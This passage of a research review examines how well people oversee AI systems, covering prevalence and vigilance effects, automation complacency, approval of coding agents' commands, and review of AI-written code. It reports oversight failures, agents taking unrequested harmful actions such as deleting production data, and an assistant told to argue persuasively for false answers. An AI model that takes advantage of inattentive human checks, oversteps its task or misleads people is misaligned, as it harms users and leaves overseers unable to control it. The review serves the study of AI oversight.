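A second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave similar results, except that people who started with feedback did not widen the category when the feedback stopped. They seemed to carry over the strict criterion they had just learned. This fits the advice in the CREST guide that long experience of how often targets occur outweighs the most recent trials.

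Studies of medical images show a similar effect. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, Wolfe (2022) had 803 people judge whether images of skin lesions showed melanoma, a skin cancer, or a harmless mole. With feedback, people were stricter about calling a lesion melanoma, and missed more melanomas, when these made up 20% of the images than when they made up 50%. Without feedback, the melanoma category widened only slightly, according to Caruso and colleagues. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* examines the same question in experts and novices identifying blood cells.

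In visual search, feedback mostly affects the size of the criterion shift. Across the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, the shift was almost one standard deviation larger with feedback after every trial than with none. They conclude that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the effect in workplaces where people rarely get feedback.

Feedback is not always necessary, though. Fleck and Mitroff gave none and still found that, before any corrections, people missed three times as many tools at the lowest prevalence as at the highest. This is probably because participants could tell for themselves that tools were rare. They saw a notice of the prevalence before each set of pictures, and a hammer is easy to recognize once found. With an ambiguous dot, people can't know whether blue has become rare or whether they have started to misjudge it.

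If this reading is right, the effect on sign-off depends on the kind of edit. An employee who compares a proposed phone number with the one in an email can see whether they match, so she will learn that mistakes are rare and may come to expect none. If she has to judge whether an AI's summary of a complaint is fair, she has no clear answer to learn from, and she may instead become fussier about wording. This is an inference from experiments that used pictures, dots and shapes, not proposed edits.

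### Rare hazards on the road

Most of these experiments used still pictures, and many let people search for as long as they liked. *Taking prevalence effects on the road* (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2022) instead used dashboard-camera clips of real traffic, each lasting a third of a second. In five online experiments, licensed drivers said after each clip whether it showed a hazard, such as a pedestrian in the road or a car braking suddenly. Each driver did one session with common hazards and another with rare ones, at least a day apart.

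| Conditions | Misses, hazards common | Misses, hazards rare |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback after every clip | 18% (at 50% prevalence) | 40% (at 4%) |
| No feedback after clips | 24% (at 50%) | 27% (at 4%) |
| Feedback only after a missed hazard | 16% (at 50%) | 26% (at 4%) |
| Full feedback, answers correctable | 18% (at 50%) | 34% (at 4%) |
| Full feedback, rarer hazards | 37% (at 10%) | 57% (at 1%) |

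In the first experiment, the criterion rose from 0.24 to 0.99 when hazards became rare, while d′ did not change significantly (2.31 and 2.53). The false-alarm rate fell from 8.6% to 1.4%.

The stricter criterion was sensible if the two kinds of mistake did equal harm. In the session with rare hazards, 20 of the 500 clips contained a hazard. At the rates above, an average driver missed about 8 hazards and raised about 7 false alarms, for a total of 15 mistakes. A driver who kept the miss and false-alarm rates from the other session would have missed only about 4 hazards but raised 41 false alarms, for a total of about 45. The best criterion for equally harmful mistakes is about 1.26, slightly stricter than the drivers' 0.99. In real traffic, missing a pedestrian is far worse than braking unnecessarily, but the participants saw only the words "correct" or "incorrect".

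The effect disappeared when people got no feedback, even though the instructions said that hazards would be relatively rare. Being told this was apparently not enough to produce the effect, perhaps because people are unsure what they saw in a third of a second. The category of hazards did not widen either.

Letting drivers correct their answers made little difference, unlike in Fleck and Mitroff's search for tools. Drivers still missed 34% of rare hazards, compared with 18% of common ones, so habitual key presses can't be the main cause of the gap.

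In the last experiment, Kosovicheva and colleagues told half of the 32 participants about the prevalence effect and asked them to watch for rare hazards. This warning made no significant difference, but each participant saw only five hazards at 1% prevalence, so the experiment could not have detected a small benefit. In the experiments with full feedback, 54 of 64 drivers showed the prevalence effect, missing a larger share of hazards when hazards were rarer.

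### Mismatched faces and fraudulent emails

A proposed edit is usually text that a reviewer can read at her own pace and compare with a source. Two further studies are closer to this task than the traffic and luggage studies are.

Papesh and Goldinger (2014), in *Infrequent Identity Mismatches Are Frequently Undetected*, asked people whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs showed different people in either 10% or 50% of the pairs. People missed a larger share of the mismatches when mismatches were rare, even when they could correct their answers. In a later face-matching study by Papesh and colleagues, the effect appeared only when people received feedback. Caruso and colleagues report that Papesh's group attributed this to people learning from the feedback how rare mismatches were.

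In Sawyer and Hancock's *Hacking the Human* (2018), participants did a simulated office job in which they handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were fraudulent. The fraudulent emails were more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Each participant received only three of them at that rate, so the results are weak evidence about any one person.

Of these experiments, the email study most resembles reviewing proposed edits. Participants read ordinary business text and had to deal with every message, and the harmful messages were made to look routine. Matching faces resembles one step of the job, comparing a proposed address with the address in the source. But faces are harder to compare than addresses, because two photographs of the same person can look quite different.

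The email study still differs from sign-off in two ways. First, attackers design their messages to deceive, while an AI system's mistakes look convincing only by accident. Second, nobody in the study vouched for the messages, whereas the AI system proposes each edit as correct. An employee who objects to an edit therefore has to disagree with a system that is right 98% of the time.

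## Does a reliable machine make the person checking it less attentive?

People often miss the failures of a reliable machine, especially when they are doing other work at the same time. It is less clear that reliability itself is the cause. In some experiments people noticed fewer failures as the machine became more reliable, while in others its reliability made little difference.

Most of these experiments simulate a cockpit or a control room. A participant supervises an automated system and steps in when it fails, and the experimenter decides how often it fails. Participants in the earlier searches for tools and weapons received no suggested answer. In these experiments, the machine has already done the job, so a participant who has seen it succeed has reason to expect it to succeed again. The participant usually has other tasks too. Both conditions also apply to an employee who approves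 edits to the customer database between phone calls.

A more reliable machine fails less often, so if people miss a larger share of its failures, the reason could be either too much trust or the prevalence effect.

### The fall in detection over time

Attention also declines when there is no machine to trust. In 1948, Norman Mackworth published a study of why radar and sonar operators missed rare signals near the end of a watch. His participants spent two hours watching a single hand move around an unmarked clock face in small, equal steps, and had to report its occasional larger jumps. Detection fell by 10 to 15 percent in the first half hour and more slowly over the remaining 90 minutes.

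This fall is called the vigilance decrement. In later studies it usually became significant within 15 minutes, and sooner when the task was demanding. In most of these studies, people also raised fewer false alarms over time, so their discrimination (d′) hardly changed and their criterion (c) rose, much as it does when targets are rare.

People get worse at telling targets from other events mainly in fast tasks, where events arrive at 24 a minute or more and people have to compare each one with something they remember. An employee who spends half a minute on each edit works far more slowly, so she may keep more of her ability to tell correct edits from incorrect ones than those results suggest.

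Automation can make attention decline faster. In driving experiments, people became worse at detecting signals more quickly when the car was partly driving itself than when they drove.

### Constant and varying reliability

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested whether people stop watching a machine that always performs equally well. Forty people operated a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while a computer monitored the gauges and corrected the faults it detected. The person had to notice any it missed.

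The computer's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between low and high every 10 minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the first group detected far fewer of the computer's failures than the second. But when the gauges were their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and the computer's reliability made no difference.

An earlier report by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* gives more detail on an experiment of this design with 24 adults. Each 10-minute block contained 16 faults. In the constant condition, the computer handled 14 of them (87.5%) for half the participants and 9 of them (56%) for the other half. In the variable condition, it alternated between these two levels.

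The two conditions therefore contained the same number of failures on average. After 40 minutes, people in the variable condition were detecting more than 80% of the failures, while detection in the constant condition stayed low. The prevalence effect cannot explain this difference, since failures were equally common in both conditions. Both groups had detected faults well when they did the whole job by hand.

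Whether the computer's reliability stayed constant mattered more than how high it was. Among people whose computer had constant reliability, those with the more reliable one had two failures to catch in each block and those with the less reliable one had seven, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how well they caught them. With only 24 people spread over four groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

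In the last 20 minutes, the computer stopped handling faults altogether. People in the constant condition then detected more faults than before, but their attention didn't fully recover, and they still detected fewer than people in the variable condition.

An AI agent that is wrong 2% of the time, week after week, resembles the computer with constant reliability. But the comparison is loose. A participant could ignore the gauges by doing nothing, and any fault she missed disappeared after 10 seconds, whereas the employee has to respond to every edit, and a wrong address stays in the database.

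### Systems that almost never fail

A machine that misses one fault in eight is unreliable by the standards of real aircraft. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, ran two studies with more realistic reliability. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. Part of the research tested whether they would notice a single failure in three sessions.

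People's monitoring was severely impaired when the system's reliability was realistic. Their performance also got worse as they gained experience with the system, and was worst on the most demanding displays. As reliability rose, people trusted the system more and monitored it less well. This contradicts the 1992 finding that it made no difference whether reliability was 56% or 87.5%, perhaps because both levels are low enough for people to see regular failures.

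Bailey's earlier dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (2004), found that people who reported more trust in the automation were worse monitors overall. The cause could run in either direction, because people who miss a machine's mistakes have more reason to trust it.

In *Near-Perfect Automation*, Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2023) studied a system that failed only twice. For 40 minutes, 73 people supervised three automated search feeds. The automation missed one target and flagged one thing that was not a target (a false alarm). Of the participants, 34% correctly identified the miss and 67% the false alarm.

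A wrong proposal is more like a false alarm than a miss, because a false alarm also gives a person something incorrect to inspect. A miss is more like a customer's change of address that the AI agent never proposes to record. The employee then has no edit to reject, so even an employee who caught every wrong proposal would not fix the omission.

Eye-tracking showed that people who noticed the failures looked at the central feed for longer and returned to it more often than those who missed them. Everyone supervised the same near-perfect system, so the experiment can't show whether participants would have looked more at a less reliable one.

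An earlier paper, *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), did compare different levels of reliability. In its experiment, 96 people each monitored several automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. Their detection of failures hardly varied with the display's reliability, and they divided their gaze about equally between the three. They did worse when the workload was high, and they failed to detect the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms.

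The study concludes that people form one level of trust for the whole system, not a separate one for each display. If this also happens in sign-off, an employee would check an agent's work on phone numbers and duplicate customers equally closely, even if the agent is excellent at phone numbers and poor at merging duplicates. The employee would then waste time on the phone numbers and miss bad merges.

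### Complacency or a sensible use of time?

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explains both complacency and automation bias mainly through attention: people either don't look at the evidence that contradicts the machine or look at it without thinking about it enough. The review treats the two as overlapping results of how the person, the situation and the machine interact.

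This account fits the finding that people watched the gauges well when they had nothing else to do. Attention is limited, and steering and managing fuel take some of it away from the gauges. The account also suggests that the employee would catch more errors if she did not answer the phone while reviewing, even if she trusted the AI just as much.

However, checking a reliable machine less can be the right choice, as with the careful reviewer described earlier. Missed failures alone therefore don't prove complacency.

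To tell complacency from a sensible use of time, researchers need to know what people gain by looking away. In the 1992 report's first experiment, people steered better when the computer took over one of their other tasks, so automation did free up useful attention. But they noticed only 25% to 50% of the small irregularities in the automated task, depending on which task it was. The better steering looks like a reasonable return for missing those irregularities.

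In the second experiment, which compared constant and variable reliability, people with the constant computer missed more failures but steered and managed fuel no better than the others. This is the best evidence for complacency in these studies, but it has an alternative explanation. A machine whose performance keeps changing warrants more watching, because the supervisor needs to know when a bad period begins. Participants were also told to focus on steering and fuel, so some neglect of the gauges was reasonable.

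Another test is whether people check more when the risk of error is higher. Participants in the 2019 study gave the displays equal attention, even though the 70% display was wrong six times as often as the 95% one. They may not have learned which display was worse, in which case their equal attention reflects ignorance of the risk more than a deliberate saving of effort. However, in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people checked an AI's suggestions more when a correct answer earned them more money.

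A company could run a similar test on its own reviewers by logging how often they open the email behind an edit. Suppose the AI improves and the employee opens fewer emails about phone numbers but still opens most emails about delivery addresses, where mistakes do more harm. She is probably using her time well. If she stops opening either kind, she is more likely to be complacent. Rarely checking addresses could still be sensible if errors there have become extremely rare, so the company would also need to estimate the error rate for each kind of edit.

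### What happens after someone notices a failure?

In the near-perfect experiment, trust fell among people who detected the failures and rose among those who missed them, because the missed failures looked like more good work. This could create a cycle in which an employee misses an error, trusts the agent more, and checks the next edit less carefully.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, measured how an AI's track record changes how much people rely on its advice. They asked undergraduates reasoning questions and then had an AI assistant argue for an answer to five of them. The assistant, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (no longer available), had instructions to be persuasive even when its answer was false.

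In the third experiment, which had 420 participants, the assistant was either right on all of the first four questions or wrong on all of them. On the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the participant had given with high confidence. Some participants had a conversation with the assistant, while others saw only a one-line hint. The table shows how many switched to the wrong answer.

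| Form of advice | After four correct answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, the assistant's good record made people much more likely to accept a wrong answer. This is direct evidence that an AI's past accuracy can lead people to accept its mistakes, although the experiment compared only assistants that had always been right with ones that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no significant difference for either form of advice.

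A bare database edit is like the one-line hint, and an edit with a persuasive explanation is closer to the conversation. Overall, 42% of people switched after a conversation and 17% after a hint, so explanations from an AI agent could make its errors harder to reject. But participants could not look up the answers, while the employee can open the customer's email.

Jones and colleagues also found that trust started high and fell when people saw errors. In their first experiment, where everyone received feedback, people who disagreed with an always-wrong assistant adopted its answer 56% of the time on the first question and 35% on the fourth. For an assistant that was right half the time, the figure fell from 77% to 54%. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, reliance did not change systematically from one question to the next.

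Knowing that the assistant had failed also did little to protect people when they were unsure of the answer. In the first experiment, participants had low confidence on the fifth question, and 61% adopted the assistant's answer even though the researchers had already pointed out four of its errors. An employee might likewise reject an agent's postcode because she knows it is wrong, then a minute later accept the same agent's doubtful proposal to merge two customer records.

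People may respond less to an AI's error rate than they should. In a preregistered study of 577 US adults, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, 2026) showed each person ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five were wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and earn 50 cents if it succeeded.

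The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five, a drop of about 22% as the share of correct diagrams fell from 90% to 50%. Bids would have fallen by 44% if people had expected the tool's success rate to drop as much for them as it did in the examples and had bid the amount they expected to win. Bids did not differ significantly between errors on easy diagrams and errors on hard ones. The study measured what people would pay for the tool, so it doesn't show whether they would have checked its diagrams more carefully.

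It is less certain how quickly attention fades again after someone notices a failure. In the 1992 experiment, people with the changeable computer kept detecting more than 80% of failures, even though at any given time about half of these people had a computer that was in a good 10-minute period. Their alertness therefore seems to have lasted through 10 minutes of better performance. It may fade over longer periods, since Bailey and Scerbo found that monitoring kept declining as people gained experience with a reliable system.

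The employee gets far fewer reminders than those participants did. She finds an error about every 37 minutes if 2% of the edits are wrong, she spends 26 seconds on each edit, and she misses 42% of the errors. People with the changeable computer had seven failures to find in every bad 10-minute period.

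## How well do people catch a dangerous step when approving an AI agent's actions one by one?

When Anthropic tested people who were approving a coding agent's actions one at a time, only 13.6% refused a clearly dangerous command. This suggests that many people hardly read such requests. But the participants had little to lose by approving, and the study doesn't show how much of their failure to refuse comes from dangerous commands being rare.

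When a coding agent such as Claude Code needs approval, it pauses and shows a *permission prompt* with the proposed command or file change. Claude Code doesn't need approval for steps that can't change anything, such as searching files. Users can also write rules that let particular kinds of commands run without a prompt.

The employee approving edits to the customer database sees the old and new address side by side, but a user approving an agent's command may have to work out that a short line of code would delete a folder. The approval prompt also interrupts a user who wants to do something else, whereas the employee sat down to review edits.

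### The test with planted commands

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for the study, which Anthropic published in August 2026. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

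Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (14%) refused the command. Anthropic's automated classifier, a model that decides whether to block an action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, so every cell of the table can be calculated.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
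| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through. Adding the testers as a second check would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

With so many testers, chance could move the 13.6% figure by only about two percentage points. The setting is a bigger problem, because a tester who noticed a command to delete files might reasonably have approved it if the files mattered to nobody, and the study would have counted this as a miss. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 82% of 107 software practitioners said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment.

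It is also unclear how much the testers knew about commands. Anthropic's text calls them "paid professional testers", while a chart caption that software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog calls them "paid developers". Even a careful reviewer has to understand a command to recognise that it is dangerous.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused safe prompts, so their discrimination (d′) and criterion (c) are unknown. If they refused 3% of safe prompts, the rate at which Claude Code users refuse prompts in real use, their d′ would be about 0.8 and their c about 1.5, compared with 2.1 and 0.2 for Ines, the more suspicious of the two reviewers described earlier. If they refused 13.6% of safe prompts, their d′ would be zero, meaning they refused safe and dangerous prompts equally often. A high c could also come from inattention, as with mind wandering. The catch rate would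 be about the same if one tester in seven read the prompts and the others approved them without reading.

Every tester encountered exactly one dangerous command, so the study did not compare common dangers with rare ones. To measure the effect of rarity, researchers would have to make, say, one prompt in five dangerous for some testers and one in fifty for others.

Anthropic was also justifying a change to its product, and the comparison with typical testers favours that change. In its March 2026 account of the classifier, Anthropic had reported that it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, and had called the switch "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action by hand. Both accounts can be right, since few of the testers seem to have been that careful.

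### Did people get worse during a session?

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed flat. This looks like a fall in attention, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study compared people who saw it early with others who saw it late and did not measure a decline in any individual.

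These two groups may have differed from the start. Suppose half of all testers are careful and catch 29% of dangerous commands, while the other half are hasty and catch 5%, no matter how many prompts they have already seen. Testers who see the command early then catch 17% on average. If only the hasty testers get through 50 prompts, because they spend less time on each, those who see the command late catch 5%. This example gives the reported figures without anyone becoming less attentive.

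Anthropic does not say how it chose when the command would appear, or how many testers encountered it late. A fairer comparison would include only testers who completed at least 50 prompts, with the command appearing early for a randomly chosen group of them.

A real decline is still plausible. In the *Let the Agent Do It?* survey, 34% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, although they were describing their general experience, not a single session. If testers did become less careful, the cause could be the vigilance decrement, growing trust in the agent, or an expectation that dangerous commands are rare. All three would grow with each harmless prompt, so the study could not separate their effects.

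### Why do users reject more plans than commands?

The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts, discussed earlier, is up from 93% in the March account. Data from OpenAI gives an idea of how many approvals might be justified. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated reviewer for the company's coding agent, Codex. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 would have interrupted the user for approval, and the automated reviewer refused 7 of those.

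If about 1% of prompts should be refused, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them, a higher rate than Claude Code users'. The snapshot is not enough to establish the true share, because an automated reviewer also makes mistakes and the two products ask for approval in different situations. Trębacz and colleagues say users approve commands without fully understanding the consequences, but they don't report how often users catch dangerous ones.

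The rise from 93% to 97% is also weak evidence that users have grown more careless. Better models may propose fewer bad commands, and Anthropic does not say whether it calculated both figures the same way. The approval rate also leaves out every command that ran without a prompt. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

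Users probably reject a far higher share of plans (39%) partly because they see plans less often and so tire of them less. A plan also states the goal and the approach, which the user can compare with what they asked for. A single command can look reasonable even when the agent has misunderstood the whole task.

Plans may also contain more of the faults that developers care about. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Asked why they step in while an agent is working, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and only 34% said it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A plan can reveal a wrong direction before the agent has done any work, when it is easy to change course. Some users may therefore reject a good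 plan to get a better one.

If most of these rejections are justified, faults are about 13 times as common in plans as in permission prompts. Users would then reject more plans even if they read both equally closely, and the prevalence effect could also make them better at noticing faults in plans. To separate these explanations, researchers could plant the same fault in both places, for example by showing the deletion of a customer backup to some users as a step in a plan and to others as a command in a permission prompt.

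### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant something at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, where the classifier makes the decisions.

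This comparison is observational, because users chose the mode themselves. More experienced users tend to approve less by hand. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports earlier Anthropic data in which new users let everything run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. If experienced users also give clearer instructions, their sessions would contain less unrequested harm in either mode. Some users may also keep manual approval for their riskiest work, as Anthropic recommends for high-stakes changes to production systems.

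Other differences could favour manual approval. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. If auto-mode sessions also contain more actions, each session has more chances to go wrong.

The percentages also depend on how many sessions the monitoring flagged. Suppose each mode had 1,000 sessions, and five in each contained serious harm. If the monitoring flagged 80 manual sessions and 210 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% for manual and 2.4% for auto mode, even though the two modes were equally safe.

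It is also unclear whether a person approved each harmful action in the manual sessions. Some may have run without a prompt under a user's standing rule. Auto mode sets aside the broadest of these rules, so it could lead to less harm than manual approval even when users read every prompt they see.

### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Willison accepted that asking people for approval every few steps does not keep them safe, but noted that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. He also wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks hidden in material that an agent reads. No independent group appears to have repeated the test that used planted commands.

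The closest independent experiment is in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. In one condition, 34 people who did not work in software approved or denied each of 18 actions by an AI assistant during a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven actions went beyond the assigned task. People approved 40% of these, so they caught about 60%. They also approved 94.1% of the actions that the task required. Together, these rates give a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about 0.7.

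They did much better than Anthropic's testers, but their task was easier in several ways. There were only 18 prompts, each describing an action in plain language, and 39% of those actions were overreach. Some overreach is also welcome. Most people (88%) approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while only 21% approved a public post saying that the user was travelling.

A second condition provides some direct evidence on whether people catch more errors when errors make up a larger share of the prompts. For 44 other people, a model automatically approved eight of the required actions, leaving ten prompts, of which seven (70%) were overreach. This group blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, slightly less than the first group did on the same seven, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Errors were common in both conditions, so the result is only weak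 evidence about what happens when they are rare.

Surveys suggest that people know they don't read every prompt. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 48% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default, with some choosing more than one answer. Most (77%) also said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, yet six in seven of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command. Either people overestimate how careful they are, or the testers were less careful because nothing real was at stake.

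In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to say this than the rest (70% versus 43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents.

Developers who said they review code carefully were also not reliably careful about approving actions. Among those who said they carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that is not statistically significant. However, developers who inspect diffs, the line-by-line record of code changes, reported that they less often approved destructive commands without close review.

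## What happens when people review code written or commented on by AI?

Developers who start from an AI's comments tend to look where the comments point, and they find few of the problems the AI missed. They look at code for longer when they think an AI wrote it. No experiment appears to have varied how often AI-written changes are correct, so any claim about how rare errors affect code review is an inference.

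Code review was routine long before AI agents. A developer who wants to change a shared program submits a *pull request*, which shows the change as a diff, with removed and added lines marked. A colleague reads it, comments on specific lines, and approves it or asks for changes. Somebody then *merges* the approved change into the repository. In this report's terms, a pull request written by an agent is a proposal, and its approval is a sign-off.

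Suppose the company with the customer database asks a coding agent to fix its program for merging duplicate customers, which wrongly merges people with different delivery addresses. The developer who reviews the agent's change may approve it too readily. If an AI has also commented on the change, the developer may assume that its comments cover every problem. Researchers have mostly studied these two risks separately.

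### Do earlier comments steer the reviewer?

*Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020) tested whether one reviewer's comment distracts the next reviewer. Eighty-five developers each reviewed one of two short Java changes. Each change contained three planted bugs, two of the same kind. About half the developers saw a comment, apparently from another reviewer, that pointed out one of the two similar bugs. The table shows how many then found the other bug of that kind and how many found the unrelated one.

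| Subject of the comment | Bug still to find | Found with comment | Found without comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing check for an empty input | Same kind | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Missing check for an empty input | Unrelated | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Wrong result for an unusual input | Same kind | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Wrong result for an unusual input | Unrelated | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

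Only the first difference is statistically significant. Developers rarely check for empty inputs because they expect other parts of the program to do so, and the comment reminded them. Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments work as reminders and do not distract reviewers from other bugs. The evidence that they do not distract reviewers is weaker. Across both changes, 63% of the developers who saw a comment found the unrelated bug, compared with 71% of those who did not, and 85 people are too few to rule out a true drop of 20 percentage points.

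The comments in that experiment were correct and seemed to come from a person. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, used comments from an AI. They planted 48 issues in 12 small programs, ranging from duplicated code to faulty logic, and analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers. The developer worked unaided in a third of the reviews and started from a review by OpenAI's GPT-4 in another third. In the rest, the developer started from a review that the researchers had written to cover every planted issue but presented as the work of an AI.

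| | Unaided | With GPT-4's review | With the complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues in the supplied review | – | 42% on average | 100% |
| Planted issues in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Different lines that developers commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average confidence (1–5) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

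Seeing GPT-4's review did not help developers find more of the planted issues. The review already listed 42% of them. If the developers kept all of those, they added only about 8 percentage points of their own, or roughly one in seven of the issues GPT-4 had missed. Developers working unaided found half of all the issues. This comparison is rough, because it mixes an average with a median and because the issues GPT-4 missed may also be hard for people to find. Still, the comments of developers who saw the review clustered on the lines GPT-4 had flagged, while unaided reviewers commented on a wider range of lines.

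The number of comments reviewers saw may explain why Tufano and colleagues found stronger steering than Spadini and colleagues did. Reviewers wouldn't mistake a single remark for a finished review, but they might mistake GPT-4's list for one, since it typically contained nine issues. Some of those issues were trivial, and in one program GPT-4 missed a serious bug that converted numbers to base 8 instead of base 16.

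The complete review did not save time either, although the differences were not statistically significant. Developers apparently checked the comments before accepting them. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted on many automated comments, but pull requests took longer to close on average.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects on GitHub. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people. Over half of the AI suggestions they did not adopt were wrong or addressed problems that the developers fixed another way. The low adoption rate shows that these developers did not accept everything the AI wrote, but it does not measure steering, which affects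 whether reviewers find problems the AI does not mention.

### Do people relax when an AI wrote the code?

Short experiments and surveys suggest that people start out more wary of AI-written code. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), 32 software practitioners reviewed four short Python files while a camera tracked their eyes. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the output of a fictional AI tool. Each passage carried the label for some participants and not for others, so differences in the code could not explain the result.

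Participants looked at the labelled passages for longer, up to 60% longer when the code was complex. The length of their eye movements, which the researchers used as a measure of thoroughness, stayed about the same. Participants may have spent some of the extra time comparing the code with the prompt, which the label displayed and 14 participants used in their review. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but did not score who found them, so it is unclear whether looking longer helped anyone find more faults.

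In a survey for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 65% of reviewers said they initially trust AI-written pull requests less than human ones, and 11% said they trust them more. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries. Respondents did not reject AI-written changes on principle, and were willing to spend effort on a pull request if it explained its purpose, had a limited scope, included evidence of testing, and had a person who would answer questions and maintain the code. Without these, the reviewer has to do work that the author skipped.

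This wariness may fade after months of correct changes, which a one-hour session cannot test. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how many planted defects people catch when they review an AI's pull requests. The closest is the study by Dissanayake and colleagues described earlier, in which participants often missed silent defects in an agent's code. However, they were using the agent to complete a task of their own rather than reviewing its code independently.

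### What happens in real projects?

Many AI-written changes enter a repository with little sign that a second person looked at them. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared pull requests by agents and by people in the same repositories. It found that 71% of the agents' pull requests received a review, but only AI agents had commented on 58% of those reviewed. People left a visible review on about 30% of all the agents' pull requests. They probably read more than that, because a developer can read a change and merge it without commenting. Even then, the reader may be the person who asked for the change. According to *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026), the submitter merged 78% of the agent pull requests that were accepted and 58% of the human ones.

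It is uncertain whether oversight is weakening. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that over half of the merged agent pull requests in their sample had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, this share had fallen towards the rate of about 14% for human pull requests. They contrast this with a study by Yu and colleagues, in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time.

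Both findings could be true if more changes receive a review but each review becomes more superficial. The pattern Yu and colleagues reported could also be reasonable, since reviewers have less to object to if the agents improve. Agarwal and colleagues show that agent pull requests receive more independent review than human ones if the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer, but less if that developer counts as the author.

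Measures of effort are similarly hard to interpret. Zhong and colleagues found that conversations about AI-written code contained 11.8% more comments than conversations about human-written code. The extra comments could reflect closer scrutiny, but agents' replies add to the count, and a pull request that somebody approves without commenting produces no conversation. Only 6,519 of the conversations, about 2%, involved a person reviewing AI-written code.

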